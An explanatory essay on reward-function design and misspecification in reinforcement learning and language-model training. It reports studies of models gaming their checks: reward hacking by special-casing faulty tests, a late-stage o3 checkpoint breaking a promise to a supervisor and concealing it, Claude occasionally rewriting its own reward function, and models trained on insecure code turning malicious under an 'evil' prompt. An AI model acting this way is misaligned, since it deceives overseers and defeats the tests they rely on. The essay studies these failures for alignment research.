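Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such functions, ten times each, under several settings of a standard algorithm. They ranked the functions by how well the agents did on the real measure during training. When they changed the discount factor (γ) or the learning rate (which sets the size of each update), the new ranking barely correlated with the old one (0.04 to 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order). One function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 further trials, agents trained on it averaged between 5,000 and 20,000 well-fed steps at γ = 0.99 and between 87,000 and 102,000 at γ = 0.8.

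But the two jobs don't always conflict. In a test with 107 reward functions and four algorithms, the plain reward performed best for two of the algorithms.

The researchers then gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning an hour to train the best agent they could. Every available algorithm could learn from the plain reward, but 97 per cent of the participants added something to it. The researchers computed the best policy for each final reward function and compared it with the best policy for the plain reward. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83 per cent of the functions gave the right behaviour, but only 47 per cent did when the two were in opposite corners.

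Most of the experts set rewards by judging how good each state was. One ranked the states, from best to worst, as neither hungry nor thirsty (1), hungry but not thirsty (0.3), thirsty but not hungry (−0.35), and both hungry and thirsty (−1). The best policy under this reward function is to stand at the water and drink forever.

The expert may have judged every state sensibly and still have asked for the wrong behaviour, because the agent adds up the rewards over time. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water and the agent gets thirsty after ten steps. A round trip earns about 0.3 on each of the nine steps there, 1 for one meal and −1 on each of the nine steps back, a total of −5.3. Standing at the water for the same 19 steps earns 5.7.

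Byrnes's standard therefore has to apply to behaviour over time, because a reward function can seem right at each moment and still fail when its rewards are added up. Only 30 per cent of the experts mentioned how rewards accumulate. One of them warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but the same expert's reward function gave that state 0.5 and failed when the food was far away.

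This was one small task with a known measure of success, which made it possible to find the experts' mistakes. Nobody could run the same check on a task like writing a good novel.

### Correct labels and bad habits

In these cases the reward function was wrong, or right only for some learners. A 2025 experiment, *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested whether a model can learn to cheat when training rewards only honest work. GPT-4o-mini had to solve short programming problems, each with a few tests, one of which was wrong. One problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, but a test listed 20 as the correct answer for 10, 20 and 0. To pass every test, the model had to write code that recognised the faulty case and returned the faulty answer, which the researchers counted as a hack.

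The researchers first told the model to pass the tests, even by special-casing, and warned that it would otherwise get no reward. It hacked 28 per cent of the time. They sampled ten answers to each problem, discarded the hacks and checked the rest by hand, which left 146 honest answers. Then they trained the model on these answers, but replaced the original instruction with a neutral one.

After this training, the model hacked significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind. A second copy, trained on the same honest answers with the original instruction left in place, hacked less.

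The likely explanation is the reasoning the model wrote before each answer. Half of the honest answers mentioned the tests, 32 per cent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 per cent noted that a test was wrong. In the problem about the smallest number, the model considered adding a condition to get round the faulty test, then wrote the correct function. Training reinforced the whole answer, including the thought about the workaround. Because the instruction had been removed, the model was learning to think about faulty tests unprompted.

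Training on selected answers is close to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for an honest answer and 0 for a hack, because in the policy-gradient formula, answers with a return of 0 contribute nothing and the others all get the same weight. The main difference is that the instruction was changed, whereas a policy-gradient program normally trains on the prompt that the model actually answered. The copy with the unchanged instruction improved, and it is the better guide to ordinary training on correct rewards.

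The effect also depended on how much a model hacked before training. Training on the same honest answers made GPT-4o hack more, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high rates, hacked less. For these two, the honest code presumably had more influence than the extra thoughts about tests, which they already had. But in every model, changing the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it. The researchers say this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack.

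Turner, who had suggested the idea and mentored the project, saw the result as a success for his view that reward reinforces whatever computations led to it. Other readers gave it less credit. One pointed out that researchers had discussed models getting high reward for the wrong reasons well before 2022. Another distinguished between making a model write a line of reasoning more often, which the experiment tested, and strengthening the hidden computations that produced an answer. Training on a line of reasoning plainly does the first. The second is less certain, because the update moves the model towards whatever change most easily makes that text more likely. To test the second, the researchers could have trained on the code alone, without the reasoning, and they agreed that this would be informative.

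A defender of Byrnes's standard can also argue that the labels were imperfect because they scored only the code, while the model's output also included its reasoning. But a grader that penalised suspicious reasoning might teach the model to leave that reasoning out of its output, so counting the reasoning as "outward behaviour" brings back the problem of lies that nobody catches.

### Good behaviour from faulty rewards

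Rewards that favour bad behaviour can also produce a better agent than one would expect. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* uses the same technique in reverse. The model answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and training then treats the answers as replies to a prompt that permits it. This stopped models from learning to flatter users, write special-case code or overwrite the function that evaluated them, even though the training signal rewarded these behaviours. In a discussion of the paper, the researchers acknowledged that in one setting the method had lowered the model's score on both the training reward and the true one.

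Two papers from October 2025, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, describe training a model with prompts that ask for the unwanted behaviour. In one test, the training examples were both playful and brief, and the researchers wanted the model to learn only the playfulness. They divided 3,372 instructions equally between training and evaluation, and asked for brevity during training. When they removed that request after training, the model was almost as playful as one trained in the ordinary way and showed almost none of the extra brevity. A plausible reason is that the request already accounted for the short answers, so there was little pressure on the model to become brief in general.

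The other paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), shows that the unwanted trait remains. Models trained on insecure computer code can start to behave badly in unrelated conversations. The researchers trained models on such code while telling them to be malicious and evil. These models behaved normally with an ordinary prompt, but the bad behaviour returned with the prompt "You are evil", and some of it returned with a prompt that mentioned only writing code, even secure code.

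The examples and their scores were the same with and without the extra prompt, but the resulting models behaved differently. So how well a reward function scores behaviour in training doesn't determine what agent it produces, even when the model and the answers are the same. A designer who says that a reward function captures a want, meaning that it will produce the wanted agent, is making a prediction about the whole training procedure.

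### Whether agents pursue reward

Turner predicted in 2022 that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning would not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. This is hard to test when the reward is correct, because if the grader (the program that scores a model's answers) gives high scores to exactly what the developers want, a model that aims for high scores behaves just like one that aims for what the developers want.

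In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed to test whether they were following the grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader favoured one style of code and OpenAI's leadership favoured the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then did programming tasks that mentioned neither preference. If each copy tended to write in the style it believed the grader favoured, the model was following the grader.

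The documents needed two authorities because a model given documents that described only the grader's preferences may infer that users share them. The researchers tested the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. The method mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, but the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader in three of four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that model's training rather than to the method.

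They then tested four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the model sided with the grader more at later stages, whether the alternative was the leadership, users or European law. Its preferences among those alternatives changed comparatively little. The increase was clear in some sets of tasks and uncertain in others.

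Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The effect of beliefs about the grader and the leadership grew from 16 percentage points early in training to 78 points late in training. Some of the written reasoning was explicit. In one selected example, the model recalled that the leadership treated any broken promise as a failure, worked out that the grader would run the tests, and broke the promise without telling anyone. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

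This is strong evidence that the late model's behaviour depended on what it thought was rewarded. It is weaker evidence about correct rewards, because the study doesn't establish that the graders in the o3 run always scored answers as the developers would have. Højmark and colleagues also found that a version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that had learned to cheat on tests was much more sensitive to the grader, with an average shift in the grader's favour of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5 the corresponding figures were only 15 and 2, so the effect of learning to cheat varies between models.

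Turner responds to reports of reward hacking by saying that the term covers two behaviours. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, such as writing the expected test answers into its code. In reward optimisation, a model tries to increase its reward as an end in itself. Turner thinks that researchers have observed almost entirely specification gaming, and that his prediction concerned only reward optimisation. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually led its model Claude towards opportunities to rewrite its own reward function. By his count, Claude rewrote it in 8 of 33,000 trials.

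The distinction is a fair reading of what Turner wrote in 2022, but Højmark and colleagues' results don't fall clearly on either side of it. A model that hard-codes answers might do so out of habit, whatever it believes about the grader. The late o3 model changed its behavior when its beliefs about the grader changed, so it was using an idea of what gets rewarded. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking doesn't specify why a model seeks reward. It might want approval for its own sake, or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Only wanting approval for its own sake would contradict Turner's prediction.

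Turner has said that it would count against his view if an agent trained in a standard way chose more reward over finishing the task when it couldn't do both, more than 70 per cent of the time and in varied situations. The agent would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself. The late model came close to the first condition when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. It kept its promise and gave up the task 91 per cent of the time, although it believed that the leadership wanted the task finished. But the invented documents also brought honesty to mind, which may have contributed, and the model didn't tamper with any signal.

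Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, and has withdrawn one of his arguments against it. He had reasoned that an agent can't learn to seek reward early in training because it has no concept of reward yet. But language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning starts. A thought such as "the grader will check this" can therefore occur early, lead to a high score and become more frequent. That text also includes many stories about AI systems that want reward, and a model might imitate them.

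Even a network that starts out with no concept of reward can learn to respond to it. A critic of Turner's essay gave the example of two levers, only one of which gives reward. If that is the left lever, a simple network with no inputs learns to pull it, and keeps pulling it if the experimenter stops training and moves the reward to the right lever. A network that receives its past rewards as input, and has trained on many such switches, changes levers after about five failures, even though its weights are no longer being updated. Policy-gradient training can produce either network. The second uses reward to decide what to do, which the tic-tac-toe player with one adjustable number could not do, but that alone doesn't show that it would tamper with the levers.

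### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* offers a toy model of when training selects for reasoning about reward instead of habits that earn reward without such reasoning. It hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. A habit such as "check the units" helps with physics problems but not with customer complaints, while "work out what the grader wants" can help with both.

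Suppose each round of training doubles the weight of every strategy that works in that round's environment, and each local habit starts with 1,000 times the weight of reward-seeking. After 20 rounds in a single environment, reward-seeking and the habit that works there have both doubled 20 times, so the habit still has 1,000 times the weight. If the 20 rounds are split evenly across ten environments, each habit doubles only twice, while reward-seeking still doubles 20 times. Reward-seeking therefore gains a factor of 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, on each habit and ends with about 262 times its weight.

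In the toy model, enough diversity can overcome even a very low starting probability of reward-seeking, and the diversity required grows roughly as a power of how unlikely reward-seeking was at the start.

The calculation also holds when every grader is correct. A model can then succeed everywhere by working out either what the grader rewards or what the developers want, and both strategies have the same advantage over local habits. Which one the model learns depends on what it tends to think about before training starts, and on whether what the grader rewards is easier to guess than what the developers want. Where a grader is wrong, working out what it rewards is the more successful strategy.

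### The argument from human reward

Turner also uses people as evidence that agents need not pursue reward. The brain has circuits that reward sugar, warmth and company, and people learn from them throughout their lives. Yet a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't securing more reward of any kind. Turner infers that past rewards built the soldier's loyalty, which now motivates him independently of reward. In this sense human values are failures of inner alignment, because people don't end up pursuing what their reward circuits respond to.

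Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope draws a stronger conclusion. If human values come from such failures, and people are the only known source of human values, then trying to eliminate the failures rules out the only process known to have produced those values. Turner also borrows a comparison with parenting, in which sensible parents expect a child to develop values that outlast praise and don't try to design a childhood in which even a genius could find no bad way to win it.

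The soldier example does not settle whether people pursue reward. A neuroscientist who has worked on dopamine objects that people do pursue it but estimate it badly. The thought of abandoning his friends may be so painful to the soldier that it outweighs everything else he could imagine in the moment. On this view, a more capable agent would make better estimates and pursue reward more consistently. Both this account and the one it disputes predict that the soldier jumps.

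Byrnes's example of addictive drugs supports Turner's factual claim. Many people refuse a drug because they expect to become addicted, even though their reward circuits would respond strongly to it. Some people with an addiction take medicine that makes the drug less rewarding, in effect editing their own reward function. But Byrnes draws the less comforting lesson that behaviour which seems like a success to the person refusing the drug would be a loss of control to a programmer who had written the reward function and wanted the agent to follow it.

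That objection challenges the central part of Pope's argument, because humans are bound to find human values acceptable, whatever process produced them. The human case shows that learning from reward can produce lasting aims other than reward. It gives much less reason to think that a designer could choose those aims in advance, as someone who wants a robot to care about clean cups would have to do.

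Human reward may also work differently from the rewards that developers use. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes argues that people can get a reward merely by thinking, as when someone realises that a puzzling remark from an hour ago was a compliment and feels pleased. He believes that people's social instincts depend on such rewards, which respond to what a person is thinking about as well as to what the person does. If so, an AI rewarded only for its outward behaviour lacks something that helped to make the soldier loyal, and we can learn little from his example about what that AI will come to care about.

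## Reward functions as evidence of what someone wants

A stranger who finds the tic-tac-toe reward function in a file can guess that its author wanted X to win, whatever an agent might do to maximise it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that robots should read their own reward functions this way. The paper notes that it is hard to design a reward function that "actually captures what we want", and it treats the function a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants rather than a definition of it. A function that is wrong in places can then still be useful, if the robot can work out where not to trust it.

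### The robot and the lava

In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects it to encounter only grass and dirt, and she checks that her reward function works on both. Later the robot comes across lava. Her function assigns lava a value she never chose, so a robot that takes the function literally may drive straight in.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write functions that lead to good behaviour, by their own true standards, in the environment they have in mind. Let v be the rewards Alice wrote for each kind of terrain, and w the rewards that would express what she wants. Let φ(v) be the amount of each terrain the robot covers in her test environment if it follows v. By her true standards, that trip is worth w·φ(v), which is each amount multiplied by its true reward and added up. Bayes' rule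 then gives:

P(w | v) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ(v)) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before the robot sees v, and β measures how good a designer Alice is. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ) over all the functions she could have written, so the formula compares her choice with the alternatives.

Suppose the test garden has two routes to the target, one over two cells of dirt and the other over two cells of grass. Alice writes a function that sends the robot over the dirt, although she could have written one that sends it over the grass. If β is 1 and three wants are equally likely at the start, the formula gives these results:

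| What Alice might want | Value of dirt route | Value of grass route | Chance of writing what she wrote | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 per cell of grass, 0 for lava | 0 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| −1 per cell of grass, −10 for lava | 0 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| −1 per cell of dirt, 0 for lava | −2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Her reward function is good evidence about grass and dirt but no evidence about lava, because it doesn't change the relative probability of any two candidates that agree about every trip in the garden.

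At a new site, the robot can cross one cell of lava or six cells of grass. Averaged over the three candidate reward functions, crossing the lava lowers reward by about 4.7 and crossing the grass by about 5.6, so a robot that maximises expected reward still crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case. The lava could lower reward by 10 and the grass by at most 6, so the robot takes the grass.

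Worst-case planning needs a common zero point for all candidates. If someone subtracts 20 from the value of every trip under the first candidate, it still represents the same preferences, but it now gives the worst case for both routes (−20 for lava and −26 for grass), so the robot crosses the lava after all. In preliminary tests, the researchers got the best results by measuring each candidate's rewards relative to a typical trip in the test environment.

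In their simulations, the robot entered lava less often than one that took its reward function literally. This held even when the robot had no lava detector and only 50 raw measurements of each cell, and the designer had fitted the rewards to samples of dirt, grass and target. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as one of these three familiar terrains. The literal robot was then fairly likely to encounter lava that the classifier had labelled as the target. The other robot had to learn from trips planned using the labels, and its inference wrongly assumed that the labels depended linearly on the raw measurements.

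A robot that avoids whatever its designer didn't consider will also avoid good things, such as an unexpected pot of gold. The method needs at least one candidate reward function close to the true one. It assumes that designers make random mistakes rather than systematic ones, and that the designer has a definite preference, because otherwise there is no true w to infer.

More evidence can narrow the range of rewards the designer might want. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets a designer write a separate reward function for each environment, then combines them. It assumes that each function depends only on the true reward and the environment it was written for. Suppose Alice considers a second garden, where the robot can cross one cell of lava or two of grass, and writes a function that sends it over the grass. The probability that she wants a reward of −10 for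 lava then rises from 47 to 84 per cent.

### Assistance games

People also provide evidence after a robot has started work. In an assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and three co-authors introduced in 2016, a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is. The robot has to learn about it from what the person does. It gains nothing by changing a reward value stored in a computer's memory.

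The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) illustrate the idea with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. A genie that was unsure what he wanted could have asked whether he meant food too. Suppose the genie is 95 per cent sure that he did, and that golden food is worth 1 to Midas if he meant it and −100 if he didn't. Granting the wish in full is worth 0.95 − 5 = −4.05 on average, and leaving food out is worth 0. If asking a question subtracts 0.1, asking first is worth 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 on average, so the genie should ask even though it is almost sure of the answer.

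### What behaviour can establish

To learn from Alice or Midas, a machine needs a model of how people's wants lead to what they write, say or do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the machine can't learn this model from behaviour alone.

We can describe a person as a reward function R together with a planner p, a procedure that turns any reward function into a policy. The pair fits the person if p(R) is the policy they actually follow. For every policy and every reward function, some planner makes the pair fit, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that policy.

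Their example is a poker player, also called Alice, who must call or fold against Bob. She has a full house, kings over tens, and can lose only if he holds the other two tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, but she calls. She may want to win his money, or she may be attracted to him and hope to flatter him by letting him win. Suppose that calling wins or loses 100 and folding is worth 0.

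| What Alice wants | Her estimate of her chance of winning | Value of calling | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 95%, from the cards | 90 | Takes the better action |
| Bob to win | 20%, from his confidence | 60 | Takes the better action |
| Bob to win | 95%, from the cards | −90 | Takes the worse action |
| To do whatever she in fact does | Any | 1 | Takes the better action |
| Nothing | Any | 0 | Follows a fixed list of responses |

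All five explanations predict that she calls. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would normally distinguish the first two. But it couldn't distinguish "wants money and takes the better action" from "wants to lose money and takes the worse action", because reversing both what she wants and how she chooses always gives the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

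This is worse than the ambiguity among equivalent reward functions, which is harmless because those functions rank policies the same way. Here the candidates include a reward function and its exact opposite, so a helper that picks the wrong one could do nearly as much damage as possible.

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. For any explanation that fits, very little extra code is needed to apply the planner to the reward function and get the person's policy. A little more code turns that policy into an explanation in which the person wants nothing and simply follows the policy. This explanation is therefore never much longer than the shortest one that fits. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also takes little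 code, so simplicity can't rule out that the person wants the opposite either.

The explanation most people would give is probably longer, because it must also specify which of the person's choices are mistakes and how serious they are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but do not prove it. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent one in which the right explanation is a single symbol.

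Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that learning what people want is hopeless. People often agree about what others want, so they must share some assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. For example, assuming that nobody reliably picks the worse option rules out the third row of the table. Evidence about how Alice thinks could help too. If her brain estimates the odds from the cards and she calls when the odds are good, she is after money. But an observer would first have to know which signals in her brain represent the odds.

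Every inference needs assumptions, even the inference that the sun will rise tomorrow. But while a bad assumption about the sun will eventually produce a false prediction, one about Alice's wants may never do so, because the rival explanations predict the same behaviour. Asking her helps only if we assume something about how her answers relate to her wants, and the paper cites experiments in which people changed their minds about which choices were rational after hearing an argument. More data of the same kind therefore won't always show whether an assumption about a person is good or bad.

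### Preferences about decisions

Developers who train reward models usually make a specific assumption about people. They show someone two short clips of behaviour, A and B, and assume that the choice depends on the total reward in each clip, G:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(G_B − G_A))

A program then looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most likely. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) argues that people instead tend to judge how good the decisions in a clip were.

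Suppose an agent gets −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the formula predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. But each step away reduces the agent's long-run reward by 2, one for the step itself and one for the step needed to undo it. The second clip has a regret of 4, while the first has a regret of 0. If the same formula uses regret instead of total reward, it predicts that people will choose the first clip 98 per cent of the time.

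A program that assumes people choose by total reward will then learn a function that gives 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away, although the true reward is −1 for both. This function, called the optimal advantage, measures how much worse an action is than the best one available.

The exact optimal advantage is mostly harmless when used as a reward. It equals the true reward plus potential-based shaping, so the best policy stays the same, and learning is faster because the agent immediately learns whether a step was good. However, it combines the goal with directions for getting there. In his slides on aligned reward functions, Knox considers what would happen with a similar function if somebody moved the goal. The true reward would still be correct, but the learned one would send the agent to the old location.

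Small errors can also matter. If the clips are equally long, adding a constant to every step doesn't change which clip scores higher, so people's choices don't determine the constant. Suppose the program learns a function that is 1.5 too high. A step towards the goal then earns 1.5 and a step away earns −0.5, so an agent that steps back and forth earns 1 for each round trip and never finishes. If the function is too low, an agent may end a task that it should continue.

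Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on small grids with simulated preferences. They compared agents that maximised the total learned score with agents that took the highest-scoring action at each step, for which the constant doesn't matter. The two performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which would do better from whether a loop could earn a positive score and whether the task should end. Adding clips that continue after the end of the task, with a reward of 0, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

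This may explain why reward models work well for chatbots. Developers have usually trained a chatbot to give the highest-scoring answer at each turn, without adding up scores over the conversation. That is the right way to use an advantage, though it would be a strange way to use a reward. On this interpretation, the score indicates how good a decision it was to give that answer, not how much the person values the moment it arrives. Knox and colleagues earlier found that regret fitted a set of real human preferences better than total reward did, though they don't think it describes everyone's choices.

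### Means mistaken for ends

Treating a means as an end is a related mistake that can do much more damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that sees someone choose vegetables over ice cream. The person may like vegetables, or may dislike them and eat them for their health. In the second case, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream instead of cooking more vegetables.

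To show how much this matters, they use an environment with three states, which could be a bus stop, a bus and a beach. A minute at the stop is worth 0, a minute on the bus is worth −1, and a minute at the beach is worth M. At the stop, the agent can wait for a bus, which comes with probability ε each minute. On the bus, it can stay on or get off at the beach. After a minute at the beach, it returns to the stop. The person wants the highest average reward per minute.

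With M = 20 and ε = 1/100, an agent that always goes on to the beach spends about 98 per cent of its time at the stop and 1 per cent in each of the other places. Its reward averages 0.19 a minute. The worst it can do is stay on the bus forever, which averages −1 a minute.

The bus has a low reward but a high value, because it leads to the beach. Counting future rewards, being on the bus is worth about 18.6 more than being at the stop. Suppose the learned reward is nine parts true reward and one part value, with value measured relative to the stop. A minute on the bus then earns −0.9 + 1.86, or about 0.96. An agent that stays on the bus gets this every minute, while going to the beach averages only about 0.21 a minute under the learned reward. The agent therefore stays on the bus and gets the worst possible result.

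In this case, a mixture with more than about 6 per cent value is enough to mislead the agent. Marklund and colleagues prove that any share of value, however small, leads to the worst result if M is large enough and ε is small enough. Their example gives a reward of M/20 on the bus, which is 1 when M is 20. But this reward misleads the agent only if ε is below 1/19. If a bus comes every 15 minutes on average, going to the beach averages about 1.24 under the faulty reward, so the agent still goes.

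The standard way of learning from choices can produce this mistake. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people choose between single moves from the same state by considering where each move leads. If the program fits a reward for each state as if people considered only immediate reward, then with enough data it learns each state's value plus a constant. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

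Knox and colleagues also start with people who look ahead and a program designed as if they don't, but their result is much less alarming. If two clips start in the same place and nothing in the environment is random, both accounts predict the same choices. The results differ because the programs fit different kinds of function. An advantage depends on the action, so staying on the bus scores about −1.2 and getting off scores 0. A reward that depends only on the state is the same for both actions, and the agent receives it for every minute it spends on the bus. The robot that shuttled between two rooms to collect a flat bonus had much the same problem.

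Something similar has happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Agents trained on a reward learned from people's choices stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely, because the learned reward was high there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with compulsions. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute at first, and then for longer. An AI that learned a high reward for these first successes might repeat the one-minute exercise forever, because a cured patient would stop coming.

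Better assumptions about people can help. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes a model in which people's choices depend on both the rewards in a clip and what they expect to follow it. The program learns the rewards and the expectations separately. Comparisons of single moves from the same place would not be enough by themselves, because the reward for that place cancels out and only the expectations remain. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because the model has to assume that people choose this way.

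### Reward as evidence for the learner

In all these cases, someone uses a reward function or a choice to find out what another person wants. People may also need such evidence to find out what they themselves want. *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, a 2024 post by John Wentworth and David Lorell, starts from the observation that people talk about discovering their values, as if they could be right or wrong about them. Discovering a value involves more than adapting to rewards, which a tic-tac-toe program does when it changes its opening move. But facts about the world don't seem to determine what anyone should value, so it is unclear where evidence about values comes from. Wentworth and Lorell propose that it comes from the brain's reward signals.

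On this view, a person can discount a reward signal that has another explanation. Lorell gives the example of eating escamoles, a dish of ant larvae. Disgust is weaker evidence that someone doesn't value the dish if people have a built-in aversion to ants in their mouths, just as a wet pavement is weaker evidence of rain if the sprinklers were on. Suppose someone thinks they are equally likely to value the dish or not, and would feel disgust 95 per cent of the time if they don't. If they would feel disgust only 10 per cent of the time when they do value it, then disgust raises the probability that they don't value it to 90 per cent. If the aversion would cause disgust 90 per cent of the time even when they value the dish, the probability rises only to 51 per cent.

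de Font-Reaulx, whose talk described reward signals as evidence about basic value, compares them to signals from the eye. The brain uses light on the retina to estimate how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the object, not about the light. Pressing a button that produces reward signals would then be like creating an optical illusion. A rational agent of this kind has no reason to press it, because the signals would be misleading evidence about what it is trying to achieve. It can also learn in other ways. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

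It is hard to explain what reward signals are evidence of. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that drives motivation in proportion to its size. In his example, Kurt tries to maximise holiness, and we can explain what he does even if nothing in the world is holy. A later post, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, similarly compares values to a fictional character, whom people can have beliefs about even though he doesn't physically exist.

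These replies explain how someone can have beliefs about their own values, but they don't fully explain how those beliefs could be wrong. A person who feels rewarded by sugar may value sugar, or they may value healthy eating and have a misleading reward signal. de Font-Reaulx grants that a learner whose signal is systematically wrong will not learn the right values from that signal alone. Like someone observing Alice at the poker table, the learner needs some prior assumption about which signals to trust.

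## Short specifications, long ones and indirect ones

Designers try to infer what people want partly because people can't always write it down. Kumar didn't know how to implement his ideal digit reader, but he claimed it captured what he wanted. Whether he was right depends on which of these four properties are needed to capture what someone wants: that a matching function exists, that a computer can calculate it, that it has a short description, and that somebody can write it down.

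### Four separate properties

The description length of a function, technically called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that computes it. A function can have a short description and still be impractical to calculate. For example, a program of a page or two could search every continuation of a chess game to find out whether White can force a win, but no computer could finish that search from the opening position.

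A short description can also exist without anyone knowing it. A million digits from a random number generator can be described by just the generator's code and its starting number. If somebody loses that number, the digits look patternless, and no general method will find the shortest program for them.

| Want | Does a matching function exist? | Can a computer calculate it? | Does it have a short description? | Can someone write it down? |
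|---|---|---|---|---|
| X wins at tic-tac-toe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A chess position from which White can force a win | Yes | Only for some positions | Yes | Yes |
| The right label for every image | Yes, given a rule for borderline cases | Approximately, for realistic images | Fairly short, for realistic images | Not by hand |
| What Joe really wants, cake or fruit | Perhaps not | Only if it exists | Only if it exists | Only if it exists |

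A 96-by-96 image has 9,216 pixels. At 8 bits per pixel, it takes 73,728 bits, so there are 2⁷³⁷²⁸ possible images, or about 10²²¹⁹⁴. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could store a table with a label for each image.

The function still exists if every image has one correct label. Kumar's label X covers images that aren't clearly a digit, but there is no sharp line where a badly written 7 stops being clear. Somebody has to settle such cases, perhaps by counting an image as a 7 if at least nine in ten careful readers would read it that way.

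A computer doesn't need the table either. Since the late 1990s, networks with about 100,000 adjustable numbers have identified handwritten digits in small pictures with about 99 per cent accuracy. At 4 bytes per number, such a network takes up about 400 kilobytes.

"Approximately" has to refer to realistic images, because nearly all of the 2⁷³⁷²⁸ possible images look like static. The correct label for static is X, so a program that always answers X is right about almost every possible image but useless. A trained network might label a lot of static as a 3, and so be wrong about an enormous number of images, but still work well on images from a camera. Anyone who claims that a program approximates the ideal function has to specify which images matter.

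A reward function can capture a want that nobody can state briefly, but a short description makes a specification easier to write and check. For example, nobody can check a digit reader by looking through the 100,000 numbers that specify it, so its designer has to test it on images.

### What a labelled dataset leaves open

Kumar also claimed that a smaller set of correctly labelled images captures what he wants, though imperfectly. This is true in the sense that the ideal function fits all the data. A function that gets any of those images wrong will have a higher loss on the set if it is confident in its answers.

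But many other functions also fit the data, because an image outside the set could have any of the 11 labels. The label the trained network gives such an image depends on the learning algorithm, which is more likely to produce some functions than others. If no 7 in the set has a bar through it, for example, the data don't determine whether a barred 7 is a 7 or an X.

Testing on new images can narrow this down. If a network reads 3,000 new images from the same camera without a mistake, its designer can be about 95 per cent confident that it misreads fewer than one in 1,000. But if barred sevens make up one image in 10,000, the test has a 74 per cent chance of including none. The test also gives no guarantee about images from a different camera.

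A dataset therefore captures what someone wants only together with a learning algorithm and a source of new cases. It can also be much larger than the network trained on it. At 96 by 96 pixels, 60,000 images take up about 553 megabytes, nearly 1,400 times as much as the network.

### Whether human values have a short description

Digits are an easy case because almost anyone can label them and mistakes are easy to recognise. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human values as a whole have no short description. He imagines a device, the Outcome Pump, that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks it to move her as far as possible from the building's centre. The device does this by making the gas main explode, which throws her body into the air.

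The user could forbid explosions, but then she might fall from a window and break her neck. The user wants her alive, unhurt and not traumatised, and would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but not needlessly. Each correction makes the wish more like a table of the user's verdicts on every possible course of events. Yudkowsky grants that a finite description exists, because the brain isn't infinitely complicated, but concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

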